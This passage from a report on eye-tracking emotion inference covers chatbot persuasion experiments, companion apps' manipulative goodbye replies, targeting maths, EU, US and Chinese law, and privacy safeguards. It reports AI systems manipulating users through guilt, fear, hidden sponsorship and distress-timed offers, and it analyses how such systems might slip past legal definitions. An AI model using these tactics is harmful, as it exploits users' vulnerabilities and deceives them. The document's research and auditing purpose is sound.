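The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, so most of the chatbot's effect must have come from its arguments. The labels didn't reliably protect people, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still beat the search page by 18 points.

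The stakes were low, and people might resist more if they were choosing a loan. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar for their book, only 30% to 39% kept it. After people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

Akbulut and colleagues tested more serious topics in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but did not ask for such tactics, and told it not to deceive.

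In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but the instructed version did no better than the goal-only version. On supplements, the instructed version changed more people's minds than the goal-only version or the cards did. The goal-only version was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.

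So the number of manipulative tactics in a transcript is a poor guide to how much influence the assistant had. Google DeepMind (2026) suggests in its summary that some tactics may lead to harmful outcomes more often than others, but says this needs more research. An auditor should both count tactics and measure what people do, in the subject the product deals with.

### Emotional tactics in companion apps

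De Freitas and colleagues studied emotional tactics in six popular companion apps when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

The share of replies that used a manipulative tactic was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. These replies typically made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. The average across the five apps is 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, used no manipulative tactics. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, which fits the idea that incentives matter, but one app is weak evidence.

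They then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it told them it existed only for them and needed them, they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

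These effects are large relative to the neutral reply, but they amount to less than a minute and a half of extra conversation. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than real users. About three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many seemed to be answering out of politeness. Statistical analysis pointed to curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, as reasons for staying.

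The tactics can also drive customers away, which weakens a company's incentive to use them. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after a chatbot pretended to hold the user back physically. The hint about one more thing, which had kept people longest, averaged 43. A company could therefore use the most effective tactic without much fear of annoying its users.

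Noticing the tactic offers some protection. A later summary of the research, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they perceived an intent to manipulate.

The app didn't need to estimate the user's emotions for any of this, because it could act when the user said "goodbye". In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. An assistant with no camera can therefore already meet all the conditions for emotional manipulation except those that involve the user's eyes.

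### Chatbots that adapt to what they sense

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the closest test of sensing and persuasion, compared a chatbot that adapted to physiological measurements with one that did not. Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot as more persuasive. Their opinions also moved further towards the position it argued for. Participants found the sensing hard to recognise even after the researchers told them about it.

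This is direct evidence that a sensing chatbot can be more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the measurements made the difference. The adaptive chatbot also had instructions to infer the user's state and adjust its replies, which might have made it more attentive even if the measurements were meaningless. Ratings of persuasiveness are an imperfect guide to influence, since some participants thought the arguments were good but didn't change their minds.

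Adapting to emotion may increase users' trust without improving how they feel. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), people used either an emotion-sensitive chatbot or an ordinary one for simulated computer problems. Those who used the emotion-sensitive chatbot found it more trustworthy and competent, but the two groups' emotional states afterwards were not measurably different. Extra trust is useful to a company that wants to sell something, whether or not the chatbot has helped.

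The evidence on other kinds of tailoring is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and others, who found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive, and Hackenburg and others, who found only small gains from personalisation. Hackenburg's group found that replies rich in facts mattered more. If that also holds for emotion, an assistant would become more persuasive by improving its arguments than by tracking the user's eyes.

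No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant is more persuasive when it adapts to emotion estimated from gaze alone. The risk is therefore inferred from experiments on separate parts of the problem.

### What a weak signal is worth at scale

A system meant to reach people in a certain state can wait for the moments with the highest estimates, so it doesn't have to judge every moment correctly. Suppose feelings and estimates follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculations, and the system picks the top 10% of moments by estimated distress. Those estimates average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual distress at those moments averages r times that.

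| How the system picks moments | Average distress, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of picked moments that are truly in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 10% |
| By an estimate with r = 0.30 | 0.53 | 22% |
| By an estimate with r = 0.68 | 1.19 | 45% |
| By a perfect estimate | 1.755 | 100% |

The weak estimate is wrong about most of the moments it picks, but people are still in clearly worse states at those moments, on average, than at random ones. The case for worry is that this small advantage can add up across millions of people, and a mistimed message has almost no downside for the sender.

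Suppose 10 million people each receive one offer a day, and each standard deviation of distress makes them half a percentage point more likely to accept. Timing the offers with the weak estimate would raise acceptance by 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.26 percentage points. Each person would accept about one extra offer in every 380, and the company would gain about 26,000 extra acceptances a day.

A sceptic can use the same numbers to argue that a company that could read everyone's messages would have little reason to add eye tracking, with its cost, permission requests and risk of bad publicity. If the company's estimate from words already has an r of 0.68, adding gaze raises r to 0.70 and the average distress at the picked moments from 1.19 to 1.23 standard deviations. That would add about 1,700 extra acceptances a day to the roughly 60,000 from words alone.

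The sceptic's argument is strongest for chat assistants, which always have the user's words to work from. It is weaker for a headset or a reading app, where people may spend an hour looking at things and write nothing, so the weak estimate from gaze might be the only one available.

Both sides rely on the half percentage point, which is an assumption. Distress might make people more willing to accept an offer or make them ignore the screen, and the effect could depend on the offer. If distress has no effect on acceptance, even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't help the advertiser.

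### Using eye signals without naming an emotion

A company could truthfully say that its assistant doesn't estimate emotion and still use eye signals to influence people. Suppose the company trains the assistant on eye data, among other inputs, to prolong conversations. Training would favour replies that tend to keep people talking after a given pattern of eye movement. If some of those patterns accompany boredom or distress, the assistant would respond differently to bored or distressed people, even though no part of the system labels either state.

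The accuracy of emotion estimates would then be a poor guide to the risk of manipulation. Gaze might predict whether someone is about to leave better than it predicts valence, for example because people look towards the button that closes the window. No published case shows an assistant using eye signals to manipulate people, so for now the possibility is a reason to look beyond the vendor's description of the product.

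Researchers have already used eye data to predict personality, which might help with persuasion. In *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking*, He, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 people browsing a museum app and predicted five personality traits with macro F1 scores of 73% to 78%. Their model used gaze, pupil size and gaps in the data when the tracker lost the eyes, on the theory that people often look away to think.

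The result would apply to new users only if the model was tested on people who were not in its training data. Otherwise, it could have succeeded by recognising individuals. Even so, the result shows why asking a vendor only about "emotion" is too narrow.

### How to test for it

An auditor can test both kinds of system by changing the eye data and nothing else. One group of users gets the assistant as sold. A second group gets an assistant with the same instructions but with eye data recorded from somebody else. If users in the first group buy more or stay longer, the assistant is gaining influence from their own eye data, whether or not it labels their emotions. This comparison avoids the problem in *Sensed but Not Told*, where the chatbots differed in their instructions as well as their data.

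The auditor should measure choices, such as purchases or time spent, because people often fail to notice that a chatbot is steering them. The offers should be harmless, like the free e-books, so that the test doesn't exploit anyone's distress.

Such a test needs a lot of people. If about 41% of users follow a recommendation made without useful eye data, as in the hidden persuasion condition of the e-book experiment, then an auditor needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 46% at the usual 5% significance level. With 400 people in each group, about as many as Salvi and colleagues had, an auditor could reliably detect only a rise of about ten percentage points or more. A vendor's report of "no effect" from a test with 50 users is therefore very weak evidence that eye data doesn't make the assistant more persuasive.

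## Find which laws apply

Most of the legal questions depend on a system's setting and purpose, and few depend on its accuracy. An employer in the European Union that used a gaze-reading assistant to estimate how distressed its staff were would usually be breaking the law, even if the estimates were accurate. Offering the same assistant to people at home might break no specific ban, even if its estimates were no better than guesses.

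The example throughout is an assistant that films its user's eyes through a laptop camera, estimates distress and adjusts its replies. The man with the rent arrears uses it at home, an employer gives it to office staff, and a school gives it to pupils. The main EU law is the AI Act of 2024, which applies in stages. It puts some duties on providers, who develop a system and sell it under their own name, and others on deployers, who use a system under their own authority.

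### Whether the assistant counts as emotion recognition

Under Article 3(39) of the Act, an AI system is an emotion recognition system if its purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. An assistant sold to detect distress meets the purpose condition even if gaze reveals almost nothing about valence.

Eye data meets the other condition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list eye tracking among behavioural biometrics. Under these guidelines, a system that tracks posture, facial expressions, and "eye closures and gazes" to measure a gamer's excitement or frustration counts as emotion recognition. A car system that tracks the same things to detect a drowsy driver doesn't count, because the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions.

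The Commission wants "emotion" read widely, which weakens any argument from a vendor that arousal is a physical state too. That argument has some basis, since pupil size seems to follow the body's activation more closely than what people say they feel. But the Commission's draft treats detecting an "angry attitude" as emotion recognition, and EPALE, an EU platform for adult education, lists detecting emotional arousal or anxiety in admission tests among the banned uses.

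Typed words fall outside the definition because the Commission doesn't regard them as biometric data. An assistant could therefore estimate the man's distress from his letter without counting as an emotion recognition system. Words have so far been a better guide to valence than gaze, so a vendor could remove the camera, avoid the strictest rules and still learn most of what it did before. People can't control their pupils the way they control what they type, which is a good reason to protect eye data, but it doesn't make inferences from text any less revealing.

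### Why "biometric" has two meanings

The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, define biometric data differently. Both cover personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but only the GDPR also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

Lawyers disagree about how much the omission matters. *Recital 14*, one of the Act's introductory notes, says that the Act's term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. The European Commission nevertheless applies each definition within its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, objects in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Commission seems to have disregarded the recital. If the GDPR's definition governed the AI Act, the workplace and education ban wouldn't cover emotion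 systems that can't identify anyone.

The Commission's reading looks stronger. The same recital lists emotion recognition as a use of biometric data separate from identifying people, and a ban limited to systems that identify people would miss many of the products it was meant to cover. But only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

For eye data, the difference works out roughly as follows:

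| Data about a known user | Biometric under the AI Act, on the Commission's reading | Biometric under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Close-up video processed into an iris pattern | yes | yes |
| Detailed record of gaze and pupil size | yes | only if it can identify the person |
| "Looking at the page" or "looking away", once a minute | probably | almost certainly not |

People have lasting gaze habits, so a long, detailed gaze record might identify someone. But the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company processes it to identify a person, so an emotion estimate from gaze will often be ordinary personal data. However, a system that estimates depression from eye movements would be handling health data, which has special protection whether or not the system identifies anyone biometrically.

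The GDPR still protects ordinary personal data. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and employees. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had breached several GDPR principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority didn't classify the voice data as biometric. It also required a separate balancing of interests for employees because they are subordinate to the bank. The case concerned voices and doesn't bind other countries' regulators, but it shows that an authority can stop emotion analysis without resolving the dispute over definitions.

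### The assistant at work

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the vendor who sells the system for this purpose and the employer who uses it. It took effect on 2 February 2025.

The Commission interprets "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people work, as well as hiring. The Dutch data protection authority includes working from home. If the man wrote his private letter on a work laptop, using an assistant his employer had installed, the ban would probably still apply, though no court has considered such a case.

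The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer must also show an explicit need and can't reuse the data for another purpose. A "wellbeing assistant" that tracked office workers' eyes for signs of distress would normally be illegal, even if it only offered them a break.

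People who see benefits in emotion recognition can fairly complain that the ban also stops employees from accepting help they want. The legislators had two reasons for it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quotes the Act's concern about "limited reliability" and also points to the weak position of workers and students. Better sensors could weaken the objection about reliability, but they wouldn't reduce the pressure on an employee to say yes to a manager, and a more accurate system could increase it.

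A shop can use emotion recognition on its customers without breaching the workplace ban, but its cameras may also film staff. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, published by Wolters Kluwer, notes that deployers then need safeguards to prevent the system from detecting workers' emotions.

The Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether the ban covers secondary functions, such as emotion estimation in a meeting assistant that an employer buys to take notes. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that the ban may apply to a company placing a system on the market simply because the system can infer emotions. It is therefore safer for an employer to ask the vendor to remove the function, or at least to prove that it is off.

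### The assistant in a school

The education ban covers all ages and levels, as well as admissions. A school may not use the assistant to tell whether pupils are bored or anxious, even if the aim is to improve teaching.

Eye tracking itself is still allowed. EPALE gives the example of software that checks whether someone in an online exam is looking at unauthorised material, provided it doesn't infer emotions. Such software is still high-risk under another part of the Act, which covers cheating detection. The gaze-aware reading assistant tested by Danry and colleagues might also fall outside the emotion ban, because it looked for rereading and tried to explain difficult passages. It would come much closer to the ban if it labelled a pupil "frustrated".

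It is less clear whether the education ban covers intentions. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the ban, argues that data derived from gaze can bring a system under it and that the ban's wording covers both emotions and intentions. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the Commission reads intentions into it so that the ban matches the definition of emotion recognition. An exam tool that reports "about to cheat" is therefore riskier than one that reports "looked left 14 times", which is fairly safe on either reading.

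Schools and employers have had little guidance from cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that authorities had announced no enforcement action under the bans about a year after they took effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small firms.

### The assistant at home

The Act classes emotion recognition at home as high-risk but doesn't ban it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to tell people that such a system is operating on them.

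The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this duty. The notice must reach everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. It is also required when a company records people first and analyses their emotions later. For a computer game, the Commission suggests showing players a pop-up before play begins to tell them that their faces will be recorded to capture their emotions. Giving notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the company wants the estimate, but the GDPR separately requires the company to explain this.

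At home, it may be unclear who owes the notice. A person who uses AI for purely private purposes has no deployer duties. If the man buys the assistant as a program, runs it on his own laptop and controls what it does with the estimate, he is arguably the only person using it, and nobody owes him a notice under Article 50(3). If the vendor runs the assistant as an online service and decides how it uses the estimates, the vendor may be a deployer as well as the provider. The Commission's example of the game supports this reading, since a player at home would otherwise never get the pop-up. A reviewer should ask the vendor which role it accepts, and why.

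In either case the provider must make clear to the man that he is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This is a separate duty, and a provider that says only "you are chatting with an AI" hasn't told him that the AI is estimating his distress.

The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the final guidelines on 20 July 2026 and left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian. They are not binding, and the duty to inform doesn't depend on them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, national market surveillance authorities enforce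 the duty, along with the EU's AI Office for systems under its supervision. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

### High-risk duties and their postponement

High-risk status will matter more to an auditor than the notice will. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. A vendor could then no longer keep its test results private, but the accuracy it declares may still come from a test with stimulus leakage.

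These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

The same regulation keeps a large exemption for older products. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the Act applies only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030. So a vendor who launches in November 2027 and changes little could avoid the high-risk duties for years. The bans also apply to older systems. The exemption refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, so a literal reading might extend it to the duty to inform. That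 reading would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the duty has applied since August 2026, and a vendor would be unwise to rely on it.

A provider can sometimes argue that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. Providers can't make this argument for a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of an individual. Estimating a particular user's distress almost certainly counts as profiling.

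The guidance is still provisional, so its examples about games, drivers and smartwatches could change. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

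### When influence becomes illegal

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability apply in all three settings, even when a system uses no biometric data. They matter most at home, where estimating emotion is otherwise allowed.

Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The system only needs to have this effect; nobody has to intend it. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes exceptions for common, lawful business practices and for legitimate medical or psychological treatment.

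Suppose the assistant waits until the man seems distressed, then pushes him to take a loan by hiding its real cost. If he accepts and loses his home, the harm is clearly significant. If the assistant instead talks him into a different free e-book, or keeps him chatting for another minute, the ban almost certainly doesn't apply. A rule that requires significant harm is difficult to apply to many small harms spread over millions of people.

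Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where it distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Passing distress isn't on that list. The man's debts might count as an economic situation, and a pupil's age would count. A wealthy adult who had just received bad news would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

Older consumer law may be more useful here. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement is a sign of undue pressure by a trader. The directive doesn't require proof of significant harm, but the pressure must be likely to change the consumer's decision. A company can usually mount a good defence by saying it didn't know about the misfortune. That defence would be much harder if its assistant had logged "user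 distressed" just before a sales pitch.

### If the assistant never names an emotion

If a company trains its assistant on eye data only to prolong conversations, the assistant is not an emotion recognition system, because its purpose is not to infer emotions or intentions. The workplace and education ban, the high-risk status that comes with emotion recognition and the duty to inform under Article 50(3) would not apply, even if the assistant had learned to treat distressed people differently.

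The word "intentions" may fill part of this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a system that detects from facial expressions that an employee intends to resign. Predicting from someone's gaze that they are about to close the window also infers an intention, though a less important one, and the definition doesn't require the intention to be important. But the Act doesn't define intentions, so the vendor could reply that it predicts behaviour rather than intentions.

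The ban on manipulation applies whether or not the system counts as emotion recognition. Manipulation is hard to prove, but the experiment described earlier, in which some users get an assistant fed with another person's eye data, could provide some evidence. The GDPR also applies, since the eye data still relates to an identifiable user. A reviewer should ask what the company trained the assistant to achieve, because the claim that it doesn't detect emotion is relevant only to whether it meets the definition of emotion recognition.

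### United States

American law has no close equivalent of the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. Protection depends on the state, the kind of data and who collects it.

Illinois has the best-known biometric law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Private companies must give written notice and get a written release before they collect a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, they can no longer count every repeated scan as a new violation.

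Gaze direction, pupil size and blinks aren't on the Illinois law's list, but gaze software usually starts by locating landmarks on the face, and a claimant could argue that this step is a scan of face geometry. The vendor would probably cite *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover face measurements that couldn't identify anyone. The GDPR has much the same gap. The Illinois law covers private employers and companies selling to people at home, but not state and local agencies, so it generally doesn't cover public schools.

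Several states have added neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system, to their privacy laws. These laws might cover pupil measurements, because the autonomic nervous system, which controls the pupil, is part of the peripheral nervous system.

| State | In force since | What the law covers | What this means for eye signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, when used or intended for identification | an emotion estimate alone is probably outside |
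| California | January 2025 | the same kinds of activity, but not data inferred from non-neural information | probably outside, though other privacy rules may apply |
| Montana | October 2025 | neural data, but not the physical effects of neural activity | outside; the law names pupil dilation as such an effect |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | activity of the central nervous system | probably outside |

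A headband that measures brain activity and a camera that measures pupils could thus provide data for the same estimate of arousal, but only the headband's data had this protection. Legislators had a practical reason to limit the definition, because almost everything a person does with their body results from neural activity, and a definition without limits would cover typing and walking.

Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act, a broader proposal, in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to study neural data and related data, such as eye movements, that can reveal mental states. The bill would mainly produce a report and recommendations, so it wouldn't by itself stop a company from estimating emotion. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January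 2027.

For now the FTC can use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A vendor who advertised "80% accurate emotion detection" because its model had recognised film clips would risk FTC action. In a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the FTC warned companies against unsupported claims of accuracy.

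Unfairness under the FTC Act requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The secretly timed loan might qualify, since people can't avoid a tactic they don't know about. But the FTC acts case by case, usually after the fact, and the unfairness rule doesn't create a general duty to test an emotion system or disclose that it is running. The FTC also has little authority over public schools.

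### China

China's approach differs most from the EU's, because it may require companies to assess users' emotions. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to be able to recognise a user's state, assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction, all while protecting the user's privacy.

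A provider could try to comply with the draft by analysing the conversation, since the draft doesn't require a camera. A company that used the duty to justify eye tracking should have to show that the tracking improved its detection of people in danger.

The draft would also bar providers from emotionally manipulating users and require a service to stop when the user asks to leave, which would rule out many of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The service would have to remind the user to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

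The rules cover emotional interaction, so they clearly apply to a companion app but may not apply to an assistant that only helps with letters. Consultation on the draft closed on 25 January 2026. A reviewer of a product sold in China should use the text currently in force, because the duty to assess emotions and the list of covered services can change between a draft and a final rule.

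## Set consent and technical limits

Few laws forbid emotion-sensing assistants at home, so users' protection there depends largely on what they agree to and what the system can do. Consent works well when people know what they are agreeing to and can hold back what they don't want to share, but eye data makes both difficult.

### What people can meaningfully agree to

The man with the rent arrears can delete a sentence from his letter before the assistant reads it, but he can't stop his pupils from widening. Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025) point out in *REFLECTing SPERET* that people also have limited voluntary control over their eye movements and may reveal personal or health information without meaning to. By turning on the camera, he agrees to share information he can't check first.

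People also rarely know what eye data can reveal. In earlier surveys, participants worried less about eye tracking than about passwords or bank details. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) suspected that those participants hadn't understood what a company could infer from eye data, so in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* they described the inferences and asked people how they felt about them.

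The researchers analysed answers from 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany. Participants imagined a personal assistant app that could infer 11 things about them, including stress, depression, alertness and sexual preference. The app ran either on a phone or on augmented reality glasses, which add digital images to the wearer's view. The researchers randomly varied who received the data and how long the app kept it. They also described a beneficial use of the data, a less welcome use, or none. For stress, the beneficial use was suggesting a break, and the less welcome one was repeatedly reminding people of their to-do list. Participants then rated their comfort on a five-point scale.

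| What changed in the scenario | Effect on comfort |
|---|---|
| A more beneficial use | higher for all 11 inferences |
| Glasses instead of a phone | no difference found |
| Friends, work contacts or the public could see the data, compared with no mention of sharing | lower for all 11 |
| The app company's employees could see the data, compared with no mention of sharing | lower for 10 of 11 |
| Data went to the app's cloud storage, compared with no mention of sharing | a difference only for sexual preference |
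| Storage for a month instead of a day | no difference found |
| Indefinite storage instead of a day | lower for 5 of 11, including stress and depression |
| Participants in Germany instead of the US | lower for 8 of 11 |

For most of the inferences, people's comfort rarely reached neutral, but a beneficial use made them more comfortable with every one. This is a problem for anyone relying on consent, because a vendor can win agreement by describing a feature attractively without changing what it does with the data.

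Bozkir and colleagues conclude that people are more comfortable when data stays on their device. The evidence is indirect, because the scenarios they counted as "on the device" didn't mention sharing. The difference between countries also calls for caution, because the American sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity, while the German one was balanced only by sex and was much younger (30 on average, against 44). The analysis adjusted for age, but the difference for stress disappeared when country was the only factor.

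The 11 inferences did not include emotion. When the researchers asked what else would make people uncomfortable about the glasses, 21 Americans and 12 Germans mentioned emotions, while 54 Americans and 65 Germans mentioned health. The low numbers for emotions could mean that few people mind or that few had thought of it.

Bystanders usually don't get a choice. If a flatmate walks behind the man, the camera films someone who hasn't seen a notice. In their survey of smart glasses, Gao and colleagues find that one set of consent methods mainly serves the device's user, and that extending them to bystanders remains a separate design problem.

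Even informed consent does little to protect users if the app doesn't do what it promised. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) cites an analysis of 140 popular virtual reality apps in which 70% of data transmissions were inconsistent with the app's privacy policy.

### What technical limits can stop

A technical limit can protect people who never read the notice. But most research on such limits tests whether they hide a person's identity rather than their emotions. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data from headsets, including eye movements. Of the 50 papers on protections, 42 covered identification and only one covered mental or emotional states. A protection could hide a person's identity but leave their distress detectable, so a reviewer should ask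 for a separate test on emotion.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | video reaching the vendor's servers | computing power, perhaps a weaker model | the assistant can still act on the estimate |
| Passing on only the selected item | apps recording every glance | features that need continuous gaze | apps may infer gaze from other information |
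| Lower sampling rate | measurement of very fast movements | precise timing | long looks and slow changes remain |
| Added noise | exact measurement of gaze | accuracy | averaging cancels it, and other sensors remain |
| Differential privacy | tracing one person in pooled results | accuracy | related samples and repeated releases weaken it |
| Deletion | later analysis with better models | personal calibration, evidence for complaints | copies, logs and estimates may survive |

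**Processing on the device.** If the laptop analyses each picture and then discards it, the vendor never receives the video. This doesn't prevent manipulation, because a loan offer timed to the man's distress works just as well when his own laptop does the timing. The user must also trust whoever controls the device. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that a headset's maker can access movement data before any protective software changes it. Only physical protection, such as covering the sensor, works against the maker, and a laptop user can at least cover the camera. Just three of the 50 papers studied physical protection.

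**Passing on only the selected item.** *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a "gatekeeper" between the eye tracker and the apps. An app could ask how long someone had looked at a button but wouldn't receive the raw gaze data. A stricter gatekeeper would report only the item a person deliberately selected, which reveals about as much as a mouse click. Neither version suits software that draws only the spot a person is looking at in full detail, because it needs continuous gaze data. The looser version can also reveal a worry by reporting how long the man looked at the sum he owes.

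Blocking an app's access to the eye tracker may not be enough, because Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) show in *EyeSpy* that an app can sometimes work out where a person is looking without it. On two headsets and a desktop computer, the average errors ranged from about 1 to 4.4 degrees, similar to those of many eye trackers. They also built software that detects the attack, so a platform can watch for it as well as restrict access.

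Reducing gaze to a rough direction doesn't make it anonymous. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, simulated an eye camera without a lens, whose pictures look meaningless to a human. Software still picked the right person out of 36 in 96.7% of cases, compared with 97.7% from ordinary pictures of the eye. It was right in 72.6% of cases using continuous gaze direction alone, and in 38.1% when that direction was rounded to one of 128. Guessing would be right in 2.8%. The rounding added only 0.29 degrees to the gaze error, so it improves privacy with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't protect users completely.

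These figures probably overstate how well the software would recognise someone on another day, because each person's training and test pictures came from the same sequence. Six numbers describing the position and brightness of the eye image were enough to identify 95.5%, so the software may have recognised how the headset sat on each face.

The evidence is mixed on whether lowering the sampling rate makes users harder to identify. *Eye Know You Too* (2022) reports that recognition stayed fairly stable from 1000 down to 250 Hz, worsened noticeably at 125 Hz and dropped significantly at 50 Hz. But in *Eye Know You* (2021), recognition in a later round of recordings improved slightly as the rate fell from 500 to 50 Hz. David-John and colleagues found that lowering the rate protected identity least of the three methods they tried, and they don't recommend it.

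How much a 30 Hz recording limit would affect emotion inference depends on the model. Recording at that rate can't capture movements faster than 15 cycles a second, so EmoGaze would lose much of what it uses. GLASS already works on video at 30 frames a second, so the limit wouldn't affect it.

**Added noise.** When David-John and colleagues added random errors to gaze positions, identification among 18 people fell from 85% to 30%, still well above the 5.6% from guessing. Independent errors cancel out when someone averages them:

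remaining error = error per sample ÷ √(number of samples)

Suppose the software adds errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees to each of 60 samples a second. If the man looks at one spot for a second, averaging the samples reduces the error to 0.26 degrees. The noise hides brief glances much better than it hides a long look at the amount he owes.

*Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) adds the noise at a different point, after an encoder has compressed a short stretch of gaze. The compression already discards some personal detail. A decoder then turns the noisy compressed version back into a realistic gaze recording. Aziz and Komogortsev tested the method on gaze data from 105 people who had followed a dot on a screen in two sessions.

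| Version of the gaze data | Correctly identified | Equal error rate | Error in predicting gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 9.4% | 1.82° |
| Compressed, no added noise | 34.3% | 23.8% | 1.17° |
| Medium noise | 14.3% | 30.8% | 1.33° |
| High noise | 10.5% | 38.9% | 1.41° |
| Guessing | 0.95% | 50% | – |

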